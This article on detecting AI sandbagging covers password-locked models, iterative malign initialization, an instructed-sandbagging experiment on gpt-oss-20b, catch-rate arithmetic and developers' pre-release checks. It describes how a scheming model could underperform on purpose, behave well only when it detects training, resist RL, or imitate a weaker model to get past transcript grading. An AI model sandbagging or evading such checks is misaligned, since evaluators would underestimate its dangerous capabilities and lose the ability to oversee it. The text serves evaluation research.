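The locked models did nothing to control how they generalised from their training examples, but a scheming model might. Roger and Greenblatt describe two ways it could respond to demonstrations. It could hold back on them, in which case training would force it towards better answers by changing its goals, its beliefs or something else. Or it could predict the demonstrations as well as possible, in which case its goals might hardly change and it might still underperform on problems unlike those demonstrated. Roger and Greenblatt therefore suspect that their own results on generalisation, such as good algebra answers unlocking other kinds of mathematics, are too optimistic.

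A model can go along with SFT and still hide its ability especially easily when the demonstrations are weak. SFT only trains the model to predict the demonstrator's answers, and a capable model may be able to predict a weak demonstrator's answers very well, including the mistakes. The adversarial lock approximated this situation.

Roger and Greenblatt propose a pessimistic test for RL called *iterative malign initialization*. Evaluators train the model as usual, but a red team, playing the adversary, periodically takes the model and retrains it. This lets the red team decide how the model generalises from its training so far. Each model the red team returns must do realistically well on the evaluators' training objective at that point. In expert iteration, for example, it has to fit the latest selected answers well enough. If the evaluators still recover the ability, they haven't relied on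 the model generalising in a convenient way.

By the same standard, SFT on weak demonstrations can never *guarantee* a score above the demonstrator's. The red team could return a model that copies the demonstrator perfectly, which would satisfy the training objective without revealing any hidden ability. Training with reward is more promising under this test, because the red team's model has to fit selected answers that may be better than anything the demonstrator wrote.

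The test assumes the worst about generalization, and a real model may behave much better. Roger and Greenblatt say only that there is a "reasonable chance" that their RL results are considerably more optimistic than evaluators should expect from a scheming model. Taylor and colleagues warn that a model might perform well wherever it detects training and keep sandbagging elsewhere, but they say it will take more research to find out whether models can preserve their goals this way. A model might also resist RL, so even a reliable reward doesn't guarantee that a hidden ability will appear.

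Repeating a few demonstrations hundreds of times might also teach the model to answer well only on problems that have become familiar, and to keep underperforming on the rest. In an informal experiment, a researcher locked a mathematics model except on a fixed set of familiar problems, then trained it on two new examples for 200 passes. It unlocked as easily as an ordinary locked model. The test used only 100 problems and the result surprised the researcher, so the evidence is weak. An evaluator with enough demonstrations can reduce the risk by training on each one only once.

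### Sandbagging on instruction

A model prompted to sandbag has no trained lock, so it avoids some of these objections. But an experiment with gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI reasoning model with public weights, exposed a different weakness. The researchers used the system prompt (standing instructions that come before a conversation) to make the model fail olympiad mathematics problems and do its best on everything else. They then trained it on responses from gpt-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, to other kinds of tasks.

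One training set contained replies to everyday requests, written in the voice of a pirate. These replies could hardly have taught the model olympiad mathematics, but training on them recovered a substantial part of the hidden performance. It did so by making the model less obedient to system prompts in general, including the instruction to fail. After training, the model was also worse at following harmless instructions, such as to say the word "cat" three times.

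In a harder version, the instruction to sandbag was present only during the test. The pirate replies no longer worked, but two other training sets did. In one, the user asked for a subtly broken program, and the demonstration was an ordinary attempt at the problem. In the other, the user asked for comments in pirate language, and the demonstration left them out. The second set has nothing to do with sandbagging, so the model had probably learned to disregard instructions rather than to avoid underperforming.

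A model that holds back for its own reasons has no instruction to underperform that it could learn to ignore, so this training may not work on it at all. Anyone who tests an elicitation method on models prompted to hide ability should therefore check whether they still follow harmless system prompts afterwards. If they don't, the method may have recovered the ability only by making the models worse at following instructions.

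Neither kind of model has to decide for itself to sandbag. Taylor and colleagues think a model that does might have to reason about when to underperform, on which tasks and how. It could be easier to catch than a locked model, because its reasoning may appear in what it writes, but it could also be harder to catch, because it could adapt to attempts at elicitation. They suggest building an intermediate kind of model by training on artificial documents that describe a situation, without training in any rule for underperforming. Researchers could then test whether the model works out how to sandbag undetected.

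### How many demonstrations might be enough

Despite these concerns, Roger and Greenblatt expect scheming models to need few demonstrations. They forecast that 100 optimal demonstrations would be enough to close 95% of the performance gap on any task as narrow as MATH, provided the scheming model is a language model of broadly the current design. Their post gives the probability as "p=0.8%", but they presumably meant 80%, since the same sentence calls the outcome "likely".

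This forecast was a judgement made in 2024, not a measurement. It depends heavily on the demonstrations being "optimal", meaning both good and close to how the model would do the task at its best. Roger and Greenblatt acknowledge that such demonstrations may be very hard to create. The forecast therefore doesn't apply to an evaluator who has only weak demonstrations, however many there are.

### When weak demonstrations reveal nothing

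Suppose an evaluator trains a model on weak demonstrations and finds no sign of the ability. How reassuring this is depends on how likely it was, before the test, that the model had the ability, and on the *catch rate*, which is how often the method reveals an ability the model has.

Say the evaluator starts with a 30% probability that the model is hiding the ability. Of 100 such models, 30 would be hiding it. A method with a catch rate of 90% would find 27 of them and miss 3. If the other 70 models also show nothing, 73 models pass the test, and 3 of those 73, or 4%, have the hidden ability. With a catch rate of 50%, the method misses 15, and the share is 15 out of 85, or 18%. In general, if q is the probability beforehand and c is the catch rate, the probability after finding nothing is

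q(1 − c) / [q(1 − c) + (1 − q)].

| Probability beforehand | After finding nothing, catch rate 90% | Catch rate 50% | Catch rate 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5% | 3% | 4.5% |
| 30% | 4% | 18% | 28% |
| 60% | 13% | 43% | 57% |

With a catch rate of 10%, finding nothing is hardly any evidence at all.

Nobody knows the catch rate on real models, for weak demonstrations or for good ones. Experiments with locked models can estimate it, but a precise estimate takes many models. Taylor and colleagues' training on a single demonstration worked on all four of their sandbagging models, but a method with a true catch rate of only 47% would do that about 5% of the time. They say they have too few models for a quantitative estimate. Testing even a thousand locked models would not show whether a scheming model responds in the same way.

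The catch rate also depends on what counts as finding the ability. Suppose a model could score 70% on a dangerous task, and the evaluator's safety policy calls for stricter safeguards above 50%. Training on weak demonstrations raises the score from 10% to 35%. The method has recovered 25 of the 60 hidden percentage points, but the evaluator still concludes that the model is below the limit. The Llama-7B results show that such partial recovery is possible.

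Evaluators can also miss an ability because they don't apply the method everywhere. In Taylor and colleagues' main experiment, a testing team that did not know which models were sandbagging had 80 hours of work in which it could train them. It caught one of the two sandbagging models but missed the other because it ran out of time to train on the hacking challenges where that model underperformed. Later analysis showed that training would have worked there too.

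A second method helps most when it fails on different models from the first. If two methods each have a catch rate of 50% and their misses are independent, finding nothing with both lowers the 30% probability to about 10%. If both miss the same models, the probability falls only to about 18%, the same as with one method. Demonstrations from two similar weak models would probably miss much the same abilities, so an evaluator may learn more by combining one set of demonstrations with a different approach, such as training with reward.

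### What developers do before release

In 2024, Anthropic used demonstrations from an earlier Claude to test Claude 3 for abilities related to cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. If Claude 3 had been hiding an ability that the earlier model also had, the tests would probably have revealed it, because the earlier model could give good demonstrations. They were probably less likely to reveal an ability that only Claude 3 had, since the demonstrations would have been weak. Greenblatt and colleagues' criticism of these tests therefore matters most for the newest abilities, and it isn't evidence that Claude 3 was hiding anything.

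Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train on the task they are evaluating, using correct demonstrations, even if they can't tell whether a model is sandbagging. Training on different tasks is a poor substitute, because the model that underperformed only on hacking challenges still did so after such training. They also note that their advice may not always be practical. A reasoning model often develops its own way of thinking, which demonstrations from another model might disrupt. For open-ended work such as research, it may be impossible to produce a reliably good demonstration. They suggest using RL if evaluators can judge the results. Otherwise, evaluators may have to train on tasks they can check and hope that the improvement carries over.

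Anthropic's more recent reports describe other precautions. The report on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic, 2025) covers a wide range of safety tests before release, in line with the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. The report on Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic, 2026) includes the dangerous-capability tests that the policy requires. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes that report's account of a check for sandbagging and refusals. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.5 grade each of 1,000 randomly sampled transcripts from the dangerous-capability tests for signs of refusal, deliberate inaccuracy or low helpfulness. The transcripts came from the final version of Opus 4.6, two partly trained versions and a *helpful-only* version, which was trained to carry out requests without the usual training to refuse harmful ones.

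According to its July 2026 report on Claude Opus 5, Anthropic used a helpful-only version to test whether the model could run an online influence campaign by itself. That version fell well short of the ability required. The fully trained model kept refusing, so testing it alone would have measured little except refusal.

Removing refusals doesn't necessarily remove sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues' testing team also trained the models to stop refusing harmful requests. Refusals fell almost to zero, but the sandbagging models' scores generally went down. Earlier studies had more success with this kind of training, often using examples much closer to the tested tasks. A low score from a helpful-only version is therefore good evidence of what the model does when it doesn't refuse, but weaker evidence of what it can do. Grading transcripts may not reveal the hidden ability either, since a model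 that imitates a weaker one without saying so can get past both checks.

All of this assumes that the developer wants to find the hidden ability. Roger and Greenblatt say their results have little bearing on a company trying to conceal an ability, because it could probably rig the fine-tuning as well. Outside evaluators would need to choose the demonstrations and control the training themselves.

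If nobody can supply good demonstrations or judge the answers, evaluators can still try to estimate an ability without eliciting it. Roger and Greenblatt suggest testing the model on similar subjects where elicitation is easier, using multiple-choice questions whose relationship to the full task is known, or extrapolating from how performance has grown with model size. A model that underperforms on the dangerous task might underperform on these substitutes too, so evaluators would first have to train it to do its best on them. That should be easier than training it on the dangerous task, since they can choose substitutes with known answers.
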